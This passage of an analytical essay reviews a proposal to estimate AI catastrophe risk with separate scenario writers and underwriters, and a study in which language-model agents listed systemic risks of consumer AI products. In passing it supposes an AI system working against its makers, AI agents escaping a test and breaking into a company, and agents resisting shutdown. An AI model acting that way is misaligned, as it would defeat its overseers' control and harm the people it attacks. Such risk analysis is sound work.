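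Neither estimate includes catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have done the exercise may underestimate the probability of such catastrophes because they know they have looked for them, much as people shown a shortened fault tree assigned too little probability to "all other problems". An analyst who has never done the exercise may still suspect that her list of scenarios is incomplete.

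They recommend starting another round as long as the better estimates and any ideas for protective measures are worth more than the round costs. The benefits should be greatest early on, because analysts outside the project also learn over time. But if AI keeps creating new kinds of risk, it may never make sense to stop.

### Why the teams should be separate

A writer looking for catastrophes that nobody has considered should be free to propose strange ones. If she also had to defend a probability for each, she might drop the strange ones to avoid looking foolish, or start to believe them, as Tetlock's experts did when they wrote out scenarios for the break-up of Canada. Underwriters are not attached to the story. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this lets them approach it sceptically and give it a very low probability if it deserves one.

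The scheme therefore relies on the writers to prevent complacency and on the underwriters to prevent overreaction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a story ends with an AI system starting a war that costs $50 trillion. A frightened official gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, for an expected loss of $50 billion a year. If the government delays new AI systems when expected losses pass $10 billion, that story alone would trigger a delay. Carpenter and colleagues call an event that can do this by itself a "red line event". Underwriters who study the story and settle on 1 in 100,000 would lower the expected loss to $500 million.

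This only works if the underwriters are calmer than the official and have good reason to be. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are just as frightened. In that case an analyst who did not speculate may do better, because she would probably have left the war out. A false alarm is most likely in the first few rounds, when few other estimates exist to dilute an inflated one.

For the reassuring case, they assume that underwriters estimate the frequency of larger calamities more accurately. They give no evidence for this, and the opposite seems more likely, since underwriters can estimate the rate of burst pipes from thousands of cases but have no nuclear wars to estimate from.

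### What the underwriters would have to go on

The usual estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the number of years, N/T. For an event that has never happened, this gives zero. But if AI blackouts happened at an average rate of 0.3 a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in a decade. After ten years without one, an underwriter can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3 a year. Any more precise estimate has to come from judgment. Even for cyber insurance, probably the closest existing market, Carpenter and colleagues cite a review that found few empirical studies of how large the losses are.

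An underwriter who estimates AI catastrophes could, like the experts on extinction, be wrong for a whole career without finding out, whereas one who prices car insurance badly sees the claims within a year or two.

Keeping the teams independent would also be harder for AI than for terrorism. The Treasury can invent a bombing without knowing which insurers cover the buildings, and the insurers can look up their policies without knowing much about bombs. Writers and underwriters working on AI would probably consult the same few specialists and read the same published scenarios. Separating the teams wouldn't correct a mistake that all of those specialists made. If they all assumed that a company can always shut its agents down within an hour, the writers would produce short crises and the underwriters would price them cheaply. Both teams would be too pessimistic if the specialists all assumed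 that no shutdown could work.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend "thick" stories, rich in causes, consequences and chances to intervene. Detail clearly helps in estimating losses, since an insurer can't say what it would owe in Atlanta without an address. It helps much less in estimating probability. Suppose a radioactive bomb goes off somewhere in the United States once every 2,000 years on average, with 100 equally likely targets and $20 billion of damage each time. The expected loss is $10 million a year for the whole country and $100,000 for the corner in Atlanta. If an underwriter took the story literally and gave the smaller figure, the agency would have covered only a hundredth of the risk. If the underwriter gave the national figure for Atlanta, and again the next year for Newark, the agency would count the same bombs twice.

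A detailed story can also sway an underwriter who didn't write it. The forecasters who rated a diplomatic break together with an invasion of Poland as more likely than the break alone hadn't written that scenario either. One remedy would be to split the underwriters' job as well. Some could read the full story and estimate the damage, while others saw only a plain description of the event, such as any radioactive bomb in any American city, and estimated how often it happens. The second group might then fail to think of ways it could happen, which would replace one error with another. An agency could still learn something from the size of the gap between the two groups' figures.

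Carpenter and colleagues accept several other objections. Real catastrophes can come in clusters. Attackers may discover a new weakness and use it repeatedly, and a blackout can bring down the banks. If the rates are right, the average loss in the table is still $230 million, but a year with several disasters becomes more likely. Publishing the stories could also give ideas to criminals, or help an AI system that works against its makers choose an attack nobody had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, though fewer outsiders could then check them.

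They have not tried the process out, and they write that the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. A trial could begin with incidents common enough to count, such as break-ins by AI agents that cost the victim more than $10 million. At the start of each year, one team would write and price scenarios, another would extend past trends, and both would predict the year's total losses. A few years of results would show whether the scenarios help predict moderate losses, but not whether they help predict losses from a war. Testing the effect of detail would take only an afternoon. The agency could give half of the underwriters a detailed version of a story and the other half a one-line summary, then compare the rates.

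### Scenarios written by AI

Carpenter and colleagues would let AI systems write some of the stories. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They had a language model list systemic risks, meaning harms that spread through a whole society or market, and compared its lists with people's.

They chose four uses of AI at different stages of development: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that teaches children science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app, so far only an idea, that would connect people seeking assisted dying with providers. They used the Futures Wheel, a method in which people write a new development in the middle of a page, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same about each answer. Three rounds are usually enough to get from a lonely person talking to a chatbot to strain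 on the health service.

Six copies of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, did this separately. Fröhling and colleagues call them agents, but they only answered prompts. The researchers gave each copy an attitude to AI, described in one or two words, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the final consequences were harmful, so how negative the lists were depended partly on the instructions. The researchers ran the procedure 30 times for each use, and a typical run ended with 27 to 47 different risks.

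The researchers also asked 84 people, half of them experts in relevant fields, to fill in a Futures Wheel, and 36 of the 84 could ask an AI system for help. Without help, the experts produced between 7 and 17 different risks for each use. Another 170 experts then rated the risks the agents had listed, and 120 more rated those the people had listed, without knowing whether a machine had written them.

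The first group of raters judged 93 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic. The share was usually much lower for people's risks, but it varied widely. It was 12 per cent for the risks that unaided experts listed for the griefbot, and 100 per cent for those they listed for the assisted-dying app. The agents had an advantage because their third-round prompts asked for systemic consequences and defined them. The agents' answers often sound like headlines about the end of an institution, while people wrote things like "People could lose their jobs".

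Seven senior specialists, whom Fröhling and colleagues call domain leaders, discussed the agents' lists for three of the uses and added 19 risks they thought were missing.

| Use | A risk from the agents | A risk that the leaders added |
|---|---|---|
| Talking toy | Young people's critical thinking declines | A child tells only the toy about abuse, and no adult finds out |
| Griefbot | Lawsuits over avatars overload courts worldwide | Software takes over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities |
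| Assisted-dying app | Trust in AI health services collapses worldwide | Assisted dying becomes an industry separate from healthcare, with weaker oversight |

The leaders' additions are easier to picture, and a toy company could act on the first one right away. The agents' risks are broader and vaguer, and the leaders set some of them aside because, like data breaches, they would apply to any AI system.

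### Wider lists or familiar fears

The agents did widen individual readers' own lists of risks. The leaders found the agents' lists broad, and one said, "There were a few risks that I never thought about in this way." Several liked not having to start from a blank page. Such lists could help a planner at the electricity company, who may never have thought of a danger that other people know well.

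There is much less evidence that the agents found risks nobody had thought of. On a scale from 1 to 5, the griefbot risks averaged 2.99 for novelty, and the risks of the chatbot companion, which people already use, averaged 2.64. Risks that people came up with mostly scored between 1 and 2.3, but different experts rated them, so the comparison is rough. The number of different risks also stopped growing after about 20 runs, which suggests that the model was running out of new answers.

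The agents' lists had the same gaps each time. Most of the risks were social or legal, and none were environmental. Only the leaders pointed out that discarded toys become electronic waste. In a trial, GPT-5, a larger model, produced 50% more consequences per run, but still almost nothing about the environment. A planner who ran the program a hundred times would get a long list and might assume it was complete because it was long.

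Fröhling and colleagues write in one place that the agents can find risks nobody has categorised before, but in their discussion of ethics they write that language models tend to rearrange what people have already anticipated. The second description fits their results better. They also did not test the dangers that matter most for catastrophe. All four uses are consumer products, and they left out risks that come from what the underlying AI models can do. A run about the talking toy would probably not produce a scenario in which AI agents escape from a test and break into another company.

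The study is relevant to Carpenter and colleagues' hope that separate judges will be sceptical, because the raters had not written the risks they judged. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average rating was at least 3.57 for every use. The griefbot had the lowest average, but its list of risks included the worldwide overload of the courts and the collapse of the legal and moral frameworks that govern personal identity. The raters were not underwriters, and nobody asked them for a probability or a date, so an insurer might have been more sceptical.

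The seven leaders were somewhat stricter about which risks counted as systemic, accepting about 75 per cent. They discussed the lists in interviews of 45 to 90 minutes, and one asked whether anybody could really trace a "collapse of social cohesion" to griefbots. An underwriter would have to question every causal link in a catastrophe the same way before estimating the risk.
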